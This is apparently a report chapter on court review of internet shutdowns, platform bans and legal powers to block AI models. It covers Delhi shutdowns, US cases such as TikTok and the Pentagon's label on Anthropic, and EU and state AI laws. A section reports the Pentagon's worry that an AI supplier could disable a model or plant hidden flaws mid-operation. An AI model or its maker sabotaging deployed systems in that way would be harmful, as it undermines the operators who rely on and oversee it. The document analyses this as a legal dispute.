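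One example is from Delhi in July 2026. A protest movement called the Cockroach Janta Party had occupied Jantar Mantar, the capital's traditional protest site, over a leaked medical entrance exam. The home ministry issued six orders in seven days suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the site, according to Telangana Today's *PIL in Delhi HC challenges mobile internet suspension near Jantar Mantar protest* (2026). SFLC.in challenged the suspension in the Delhi High Court on a Friday, but defects in its petition kept the case off that day's list. On Saturday the education minister resigned, the protesters went home and the internet came back. SFLC.in withdrew its case on Monday, as The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026) reports. The case ended without a ruling, as did the American lawsuit over Anthropic's models.

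The movement returned in October to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner. The day before the protest, the Supreme Court told the authorities not to impose a blanket shutdown of the metro and trains. That night the government suspended mobile internet for 24 hours within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of government. On 11 October the judges issued contempt notices, which require officials to explain why they should not be punished for disobeying the court. The notices concerned transport and movement, but Open Magazine's *Delhi protest* (2026) reports that the judges also said officials should not obstruct internet access unnecessarily. The home secretary apologised unconditionally but defended the shutdown as necessary for public order. Prokerala's *Oct 10 protest curbs* (2026) reports that his ministry then explained that every reply to a contempt notice has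 to begin with an apology. Thapliyal's *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown* (2026) describes a separate petition asking the court to examine the shutdown itself.

The shutdown cut mobile data in part of one city for a day, a far smaller restriction than the Kashmir blackout, and the government had to explain it under oath within days. The 2020 ruling may partly explain this. But a government facing one rally in the capital has little reason to impose a longer or wider shutdown anyway.

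### How long the rulings took

Courts acted faster in two other cases in the table. The Calcutta High Court suspended an internet shutdown imposed during exams in West Bengal in March 2022, and Turkey's Constitutional Court ended a ban on Twitter in April 2014.

| Restriction | Time from restriction to ruling | What the court did | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal, exam shutdown, 2022 | 3 days | Suspended the order | Assam cut mobile internet for exams in August |
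| Zimbabwe, national shutdown, 2019 | 6 days | Set the order aside, told companies to restore service | None recorded in 2025 |
| Turkey, Twitter, 2014 | 2 weeks | Found a violation, told officials to end the ban | Access returned the next day; Wikipedia blocked from 2017 |
| India, Kashmir, 2019 | 5 months | Ordered officials to review the orders | No 4G until February 2021 |
| France, TikTok, 2024 | 10½ months | Annulled the order | None recorded in 2025 |
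| Nigeria, Twitter, 2021 | 13 months | Declared the ban unlawful | Two shutdowns in 2025 |
| Senegal, 2023 | Almost 2 years | Declared the shutdowns unlawful | New government; none recorded in 2025 |
| Togo, 2017 | 2 years 9 months | Awarded compensation, asked for a law | Slowed internet in 2025 |
| Turkey, Google Sites, 2009 | 3½ years | Found a violation, awarded damages | Wider blocking law in 2015 |
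| Russia, shared address, 2012 | 7½ years | Found a violation, awarded damages | 17 domestic shutdowns in 2025 |
| Turkey, YouTube, 2008 | 7½ years | Found a violation | Five shutdowns in 2025 |

The 2025 figures come from Rosson and Anthonio and are a crude measure of whether states obeyed the rulings. Senegal cut mobile data again in early 2024, before the ECOWAS court ruled, and stopped after voters changed the government. Zimbabwe and France may have had no crisis that would have led them to restrict access. The safer conclusion is that a ruling against a state does not reliably prevent the next shutdown, since five of the eight states in the table recorded at least one in 2025.

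The regional courts are slow partly by design. Claimants normally have to exhaust the courts of their own country before going to Strasbourg, although the ECOWAS court does not require this. The cases were mostly about compensation and principle for the users who brought them. But the judgments can still help other people, because a lawyer challenging a new block can cite Yıldırım's case on the first day, when the argument is most useful.

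### What made court review effective

The West Bengal government planned to suspend the internet in parts of seven districts for a few hours on exam days between 7 and 16 March. Ashlesh Biradar of the Internet Freedom Foundation sued on 8 March. The state published its order and the review committee's findings only after he sued, according to Maheshwari and Daka (2024) in *Curtains over Connectivity*. Two days later the judges suspended the order. Their grounds, according to The Quint, were that the official who signed the order had no authority to do so, that it identified no public emergency, and that it was disproportionate. MediaNama (2022) reported that the foundation's director called it India's first stay of an internet shutdown.

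Speed mattered most here. If the judges had taken another week, the exams would have been over and Biradar's case would probably have ended as the Delhi petition did. They could act quickly because an interim order only requires a judge to decide that the challenge looks strong and that waiting would do harm. In New Caledonia, the judge hearing the urgent request asked the claimants to show that the ban seriously affected them personally, which is almost impossible when only one app among many is blocked. If judges counted the loss to everyone on the network, more requests for interim orders would succeed.

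Publication mattered because the defects were in the text of the order, where the judges could see who had signed it and what reasons it gave. Singh and Mishra (2022), two lawyers at the foundation, write in *Internet Shutdowns to Prevent Cheating During Exams is a Disproportionate Measure* that the order cited "unlawful activities" when the real aim was to stop cheating. If so, the stated reason was a rather harmless pretext. The law allowed shutdowns for emergencies but not for exams, so officials made an exam sound more like an emergency. No judge could have noticed this without seeing the order. The Wire's *Telecom companies confirm Delhi internet shutdown order* reports that during one shutdown in Delhi, telecom companies confirmed they had received an order, but the public did not know which authority had issued it.

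Exam shutdowns continued after the Calcutta ruling. The Internet Society records that in August 2022 the government of Assam suspended mobile internet in 25 of its 35 districts for a recruitment exam. A stay applies only to the order being challenged, so someone has to sue again to stop the next shutdown.

Judges also have to be independent enough to rule against the government while it still cares about the outcome. Turkey's Constitutional Court did this in 2014, after Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government blocked Twitter ten days before local elections. Recordings that appeared to implicate his circle in corruption were circulating there at the time. The court took the case without waiting for the lower courts to finish. In 2016, after a failed coup, the police arrested two of the court's members. When Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017, the court took more than two and a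 half years to find a violation, and six of its 16 judges dissented. The arrests may not explain the delay, but they are unlikely to have encouraged the other judges to rule faster.

Review by officials is a poor substitute for review by courts. India's review committees are made up of senior civil servants judging their own administration's decisions, and their findings rarely become public. In May 2020 the Supreme Court put the home secretary in charge of deciding whether Kashmir should have 4G. In October 2026 a later home secretary had to explain the Delhi restrictions to the court.

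Even a fast order from an independent judge can fail to prevent a block. In May 2025 seven organisations sued in Kenya over the internet failure during the 2024 protests and the blocks on Telegram during exams. A High Court judge soon forbade the authorities to disrupt the internet until the court had decided the case, but Kenya blocked Telegram again during that year's exams. Rosson and Anthonio described the case as pending in March 2026. If the judges order the government and the internet providers to produce their records for June 2024, the public may learn whether a cable broke or an official ordered the shutdown, which shutdown trackers cannot establish.

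Who receives a court's order may also matter. Tagu told Zimbabwe's telecom companies to resume full service immediately, and they had strong commercial reasons to obey. The Sindh High Court told Pakistan's interior ministry to withdraw its letter about X, and India's Supreme Court told the authorities in Kashmir to review their own orders. In both cases, the officials who wanted the restriction still controlled when it would end.

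## How US courts have judged security claims about software and AI

None of the foreign rulings on shutdowns and platform bans rested on a finding of pretext. On 27 August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, made such a finding when she ruled that the Pentagon had labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk to punish it for criticising the government. Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second, very similar label against the company.

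American judges have dealt with security claims about software since the 1990s, when the government treated encryption as a weapon.

### Encryption in a book and on a disk

In the early 1990s, encryption software was on the US munitions list alongside missiles and tanks, and exporting it required a licence. The government had a serious interest in controlling it, because encryption could prevent US intelligence agencies from understanding the foreign communications they intercepted.

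Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled for him two to one.

The majority first found that source code is speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, which needs strict safeguards, and this system had hardly any. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, they could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The judges objected to the officials'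 unlimited discretion and did not have to decide how dangerous the program was. A system with clear criteria, deadlines and court review might therefore have survived.

The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling. In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code, but less strongly than ordinary speech because code also makes machines do things.

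Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success. He asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book with source code printed in the back, and officials said he could export it freely. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and they called it a munition. They explained that each program on the disk was in its own file and easy to compile, whereas a reader of the book would have to type the code in.

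Karn argued that this distinction was irrational, but in 1996 a federal judge refused to consider the argument because Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items officials put on the munitions list. Karn could still claim that the decision violated the Constitution, but the judge applied intermediate scrutiny and left the security question to the president. Control of encryption then moved to the Commerce Department, and no appeals court decided whether Karn was right.

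### From source code to a running model

Bernstein's argument helps a developer who wants to publish training code, because researchers read such code much as they read his. It is weaker for model weights, which researchers study but nobody can read as an explanation. It does not directly cover someone who only uses a model, like the lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable a question, because she never sees any code.

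A lawyer defending access would do better to argue that the answers themselves are words, and that Americans have a constitutional right to receive information. An order requiring a licence before anyone may receive any answer looks much like a prior restraint. The government would reply that a model that can break into a network does more than produce words. The Legion suit over the June 2026 order might have tested these arguments, but it ended without a ruling. The lawyer in Toronto would need an American company or customer to make these arguments for her, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

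Karn's case shows that if Congress has barred judges from asking whether officials had good reason to control an item, a claimant can win only on constitutional grounds, and even then the judge may defer to the officials.

### The rule against contrived reasons

In 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Several states and advocacy groups sued, fearing that immigrant families would not return the form and that their areas would lose seats in Congress.

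In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine Supreme Court justices found that the evidence did not match Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which was to help enforce voting rights law. Ross had begun trying to add the question soon after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His staff first tried to get immigration and homeland security officials to request it. The Justice Department made its request only after Ross had contacted the attorney general, and then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must give genuine reasons, because "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose" of having courts review them.

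The Supreme Court accepted that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the power to add a citizenship question to the census, and that the evidence before him could have justified it. It also accepted that an official may make up his mind early or have other, unstated reasons. Ross lost because the reason he gave did almost nothing to explain his decision. He could have tried again with an honest reason, but the census forms had to be printed and the administration soon gave up.

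Claimants will seldom have such good evidence. Judges normally consider only the file that the agency compiles, but in Ross's case a trial judge had ordered officials to hand over more emails and answer questions. The rule also comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to laws passed by Congress or to most export control decisions. A court might therefore be unable to review an export control even if the official reason for it were as contrived as Ross's, unless the claimant could bring a constitutional claim.

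### TikTok and the second motive

In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The app had about 170 million American users. The government justified the law by arguing that China could obtain those users' data and secretly manipulate what they saw.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, two days before it took effect. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because they considered the law content-neutral: it targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app rather than any message.

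TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force it to hand over Americans' data. The justices deferred to the government's prediction, since Chinese law allows such demands and officials need not wait for the harm to happen. TikTok also pointed out that other apps collect similar data, and suggested milder measures such as disclosure rules or limits on data sharing. Neither point helped much, because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the government to tackle every similar app at once or choose the mildest option.

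The fear of manipulation was harder to accept as a justification, because a law that Congress passed to change what people see might have to survive strict scrutiny. The justices did not decide whether that fear could justify a ban. They asked instead whether Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. They concluded that it would have, because the committee report discussed data at length and no legislator appeared to dispute the data risk.

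This test is easier for governments to meet than the European one from Merabishvili's case, which depends on which purpose predominated. Several legislators had publicly complained about what young Americans were watching on TikTok, including videos about the war in Gaza. Even if most of the votes for the law had come from such complaints, it could still pass the test if data protection alone would have been enough reason to enact it. Justice Neil Gorsuch voted to uphold the law but doubted that it was content-neutral. He was also glad that his colleagues had not relied on the secret evidence the government had filed.

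Donald Trump became president three days after the ruling and told officials not to enforce the law. TikTok stayed online, and a year later a group of mostly American investors took control of its US business. The delay makes the danger look less urgent than the government had claimed in court, but it is weak evidence of Congress's motives for passing the law the year before the ruling.

The government could rely heavily on this ruling to defend a law against a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek, provided the chatbot collected similar data. The justices stressed how much their reasoning depended on foreign control, so the ruling could not give the same support to a ban on an American chatbot.

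### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a smooth start, in which the company received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms always forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither monitor the military's use of Claude nor stop it.

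In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. Amodei, its chief executive, offered to help the military move to another supplier if they could not agree. Meanwhile, both sides aired their views in public.

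Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs. This second threat implied that the government could not do without Claude, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

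Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to apply the label and barred companies that do business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this order meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer its customers' questions.

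The label comes from a 2011 law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. Congress was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts. According to Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal decision and a second one under a broader procurement law from 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that companies must challenge decisions under the 2018 law within 60 days, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

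### The government's case

The Pentagon justified the label with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that new versions might contain hidden flaws. He also wrote that the company had demanded a say in operational decisions, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions press reports linking the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

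Some of the government's argument deserves to be taken seriously. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, and its maker trains every new version. Commanders need to know that the software will work in combat, whatever its maker thinks of the war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

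The government also had a reasonable argument about timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalized for it, and the government acted only after the company refused the contract term. Officials claimed they would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly.

### How the judge found retaliation

Lin blocked all three measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude. She delayed her order for seven days so the government could seek an emergency suspension. The government appealed but did not ask for one.

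By August, Lin had the Pentagon's official file and could grant summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, which is possible when the important facts are undisputed. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. Officials could then escape liability only by showing that they would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that they could have.

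Michael's memorandum gave Anthropic much of the evidence it needed, of a kind that officials with something to hide seldom put in writing. He wrote that the company had gone from a manageable problem to an unacceptable threat during the negotiations, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

When they announced the measures, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". No one had yet assessed the risk. Michael finished his memorandum on the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designation the day after that. Lin inferred that officials had assembled the file to justify a decision already made.

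The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that he thought they were "very close here". Two days before that email, he had described Anthropic as hostile and unacceptably dangerous. In April the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos with Anthropic, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The government offered no evidence explaining why it would want help from a company it suspected of sabotage.

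Its lawyers argued that the continued talks proved the dispute was not about speech. Lin thought the talks showed a private negotiation going fairly well alongside public punishment for criticism.

The government also retreated from its technical argument. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud companies test each new version first. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of updates, and by the summer the government said that real-time access had never been its true concern. It conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than any other company's. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, a view officials based largely on the company's public statements.

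Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that Congress and his own department had written for this kind of decision. The law required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent didn't discuss any. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the department used one from its contract negotiator.

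Citing the census case, Lin wrote that the Pentagon's reasons "appear pretextual". She found that the measures violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a hearing, and that the label was unlawful. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and conceded that no statute allowed it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with its claims against some agencies that had not acted or had taken only interim steps.

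Lin's evidence that security was not the main reason is very strong. It is harder to tell whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them or for refusing to sign. A hard bargainer might also threaten a supplier, carry out the threat, and keep negotiating. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in force for two years before anyone called them a danger, and that officials first raised the security label after the quarrel became public. But in January Hegseth had also ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so the timing fits both explanations. Either motive would make the security label a pretext, but the difference matters in law because the First Amendment protects criticism much better than it protects a refusal to accept a customer's terms.

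### The opposite result in Washington

The Washington judges were more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled against Anthropic, two to one.

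Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The 2011 law refers to an adversary and sabotage. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require bad intent. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, the majority thought the risk remained even without a remote off switch. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2011 law.

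The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because Congress had listed it with words like "sabotage". She warned that, under a broader reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat too.

The two courts drew different conclusions about free speech from much the same events. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. But the majority was reviewing a narrower measure than Lin was. A company could plausibly lose military work for refusing the military's terms, but that refusal is a much weaker explanation for a ban on Claude across the whole government, including agencies with no part in national security.

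The majority's worry about unpredictability is less convincing. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every large AI model, including those of the companies that would replace Anthropic. If opacity is enough to justify the label, the secretary can call almost any AI supplier a risk.

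The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Its petition argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the Washington judges ruled.

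### What the California ruling covers

Lin's ruling is about government contracts and punishment for speech. The labels did not stop the public from using Claude, and she did not decide when a government may do that. She repeatedly acknowledged that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and hire another company.

Lin also left open whether a developer's choices about how its model behaves are protected expression, a question that would matter more to ordinary users. Civil liberties groups argued that they are, in a brief described in *Anthropic v. Department of War* (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). If judges accepted that argument, an order to change or withdraw a chatbot would restrict speech even if its developer had never criticised anyone. Lin did not need to decide this because Amodei's essays and interviews were obviously speech.

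If officials withdrew a public model soon after its developer criticized them in the press, the developer could bring nearly the same case as Anthropic. A nurse who used the model to translate for her patients would have to argue instead that she had a right to the information, because nobody had punished her for speaking. The government might well persuade a judge that other chatbots were still available to her.

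### What judges were able to examine

| Case | Who sued | What judges could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, 1996 | An engineer | The constitutional claim, but not the choice of items to control | Lost |
| Bernstein, 1999 | A mathematician | The licensing rules | Won, but the ruling was later withdrawn |
| Census, 2019 | States, cities and advocacy groups | The official file, plus emails and testimony | Won |
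| TikTok, 2025 | The company and some of its users | The law and the public record | Lost |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | The company | The official file, public statements and emails | Won on most claims |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | The company | The official file, under a broader law | Lost, rehearing requested |

In both cases where judges rejected the official reason as contrived, they could compare it with what officials had written to one another or to the company. The Pentagon had to file its memorandum in court, so Lin could compare it with the email Michael sent that same week. Without that record, the government could have kept claiming there was a danger of sabotage, a claim its own lawyers later stopped defending.

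A claimant also needs money and a reason to fight. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and its chief science officer could explain how its models work. It also had supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Bernstein didn't have that kind of money, but EFF backed his case. The people who lose the most from a ban as a group may have neither the money nor enough reason to sue, particularly if each of them loses only a little.

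Karn had a good argument and a sympathetic example, but Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision he challenged. The Pentagon issued its labels under laws that allow judicial review, although the 2018 law required Anthropic to file its challenge in one specific court by a short deadline.

TikTok and Anthropic both had money, a substantial record and a right to review, and each still lost a case in Washington. Those advantages got their arguments a proper hearing, but the outcome then depended more on how broad the law was. When a law requires proof of sabotage, a court has to compare a weak security claim with the facts, but a government with a hidden motive has very little to prove when the law requires only that a supplier could change its product.

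Even Lin needed 17 days to issue her first order, and the June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos was over in 18.

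## Legal powers to block AI models and the review they allow

US officials took Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026 using an export law that Congress had not written for chatbots. The European Union has a law written for this purpose. Since 2 August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to take general-purpose AI models off the European market. These models can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. California and New York instead require developers to disclose information, and Montana has limited what its own officials may restrict.

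Legal texts can't reveal what officials intend. They do show what officials with bad intentions would have to prove, how soon, and to whom.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test for and reduce large-scale dangers, which the Act calls systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that companies had these duties for a year before the European Commission could enforce them.

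According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules on models. A minister in Rome or Budapest therefore can't use those rules to block a chatbot before an election, though national governments keep their own powers over data protection and national security.

The main power, set out on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission ask a company, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it asks for risk reduction, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't require this before withdrawal, which is a much harsher measure. Judges may well require it anyway, since withdrawal could hardly be necessary if nobody had examined the danger. The Commission can hold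 talks with the company first and make the company's promises binding, but it doesn't have to.

A company that deliberately or negligently ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million.

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs a "prima facie finding", meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the AI Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation sets no time limit for such an order.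 It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The Commission may have exceeded its authority. Article 101 required it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that can end in a fine, but neither that article nor Article 93 mentions interim bans. A company could argue that a power to take a product away from millions of people is not a procedural detail and that legislators should have voted on it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers withdrawal and that it has only set the timing, but Article 93 refers to requests, while an interim measure is an order.

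### How a European block would proceed

If Amazon had taken its warning about Fable to the European Commission, the Commission would have needed more than a frightening report about the model to issue an urgent order. It would have had to identify an apparent breach of the Act, for example that Anthropic had not properly reduced a systemic risk.

Anthropic would also have had procedural rights. The Act borrows them from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a product safety law, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. If the matter is too urgent, the Commission can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.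 That is much better than 90 minutes and no written evidence, but the Commission would be reviewing its own decision, a weakness shared by India's review committees.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then ask for the file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents unredacted if they don't share them with the company's own staff. A government that says its evidence is too sensitive to disclose could sensibly copy this arrangement. However, the company has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. The judge in California found much of her evidence against the Pentagon in an internal memorandum, and a company facing a Commission fine would probably need a court order to obtain anything similar.

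The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the text quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page. The Commission might argue that a request is not yet a decision, but judges would probably reject this, because ignoring a request can lead to a fine. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If they reviewed a block, they would check whether the Commission had the power to impose it, followed the procedure and acted proportionately. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows restrictions on free expression only if they are necessary and "genuinely" meet a public objective.

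The EU treaties also let judges annul a decision for misuse of powers, meaning that officials used a power mainly for a purpose other than the stated one. A company can therefore argue directly that the stated purpose is a pretext, but it would need objective and consistent evidence, and such claims rarely succeed.

A block stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it. The company has two months to sue and can ask for an urgent suspension, but the EU courts usually do not treat lost revenue as irreparable, because it can be compensated later. Users have even less chance, because someone who challenges a decision addressed to somebody else must show "direct and individual concern". A hospital that used the model in the same way as thousands of other customers would probably fail that test.

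PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes separate channels for complaints to the AI Office from members of the public, businesses that build products on another company's model, and insiders who want to stay anonymous. All three are meant for reporting companies that break the Act, not for users who think the Commission was wrong to block something.

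In July 2026 the EU also gave the AI Office power over many products built on models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Office supervises most chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI tools inside the largest platforms. It can restrict or withdraw these products, but must first notify the authorities of the countries affected.

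The same regulation shows that legislators can define a danger precisely. It bans AI tools intended to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. The second ban describes Grok's fault in January 2026 almost exactly, so xAI could have learned from the law what it had to fix.

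### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not let officials block a model. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and higher for repeat violations.

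Legislators in New York and California had passed stronger bills. New York's would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that ban removed. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct by developers. An attorney general who wants a model withdrawn must now rely on some other law, such as consumer protection, and persuade a judge.

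| Power | Who acts | Finding required | Notice | Duration | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to withdraw a model | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally ten working days | No limit set | EU courts |
| EU urgent interim order | European Commission | Apparent breach and urgent risk of serious damage | Hearing can come afterwards | No limit set | EU courts |
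| California, SB 53 | Attorney general, for penalties only | Breach of the disclosure rules | Through a lawsuit | No blocking power | State courts |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general, for penalties only | Breach of the disclosure rules | Through a lawsuit | No blocking power | State courts |

Disclosure rules don't authorise anyone to cut off users, so they are hard to use as a pretext for doing so. They may also make pretexts easier to detect, because they create a dated record of what a company told officials. But SB 53 was already in force in June 2026 and did little to clarify the dispute over Fable. Most incidents count as critical under that law only if somebody has been hurt, and nobody reported that Amazon's technique had hurt anyone. California also keeps the incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries.

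### Montana's right to compute

Montana's governor signed a law of the opposite kind on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". Legislators based this protection on the property and free expression clauses of the state constitution. Their definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, platforms and machine learning, so the act covers chatbots as well as graphics cards.

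Under the act, restrictions that infringe these rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is close to strict scrutiny and much harder for officials to meet than the intermediate scrutiny that the TikTok ban survived. The act also says an interest is compelling only if officials can't achieve it by less restrictive means.

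The act has no general exception for safety. It gives four examples of compelling interests: requiring risk plans for critical infrastructure run by AI, and addressing fraud and deception, harm from deepfakes that someone knowingly distributes, and nuisances caused by data centres. Officials can argue for others. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature accepted only public health or safety as compelling interests, and also required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to disable the AI. The final act requires them only to write a risk management policy after they deploy the AI.

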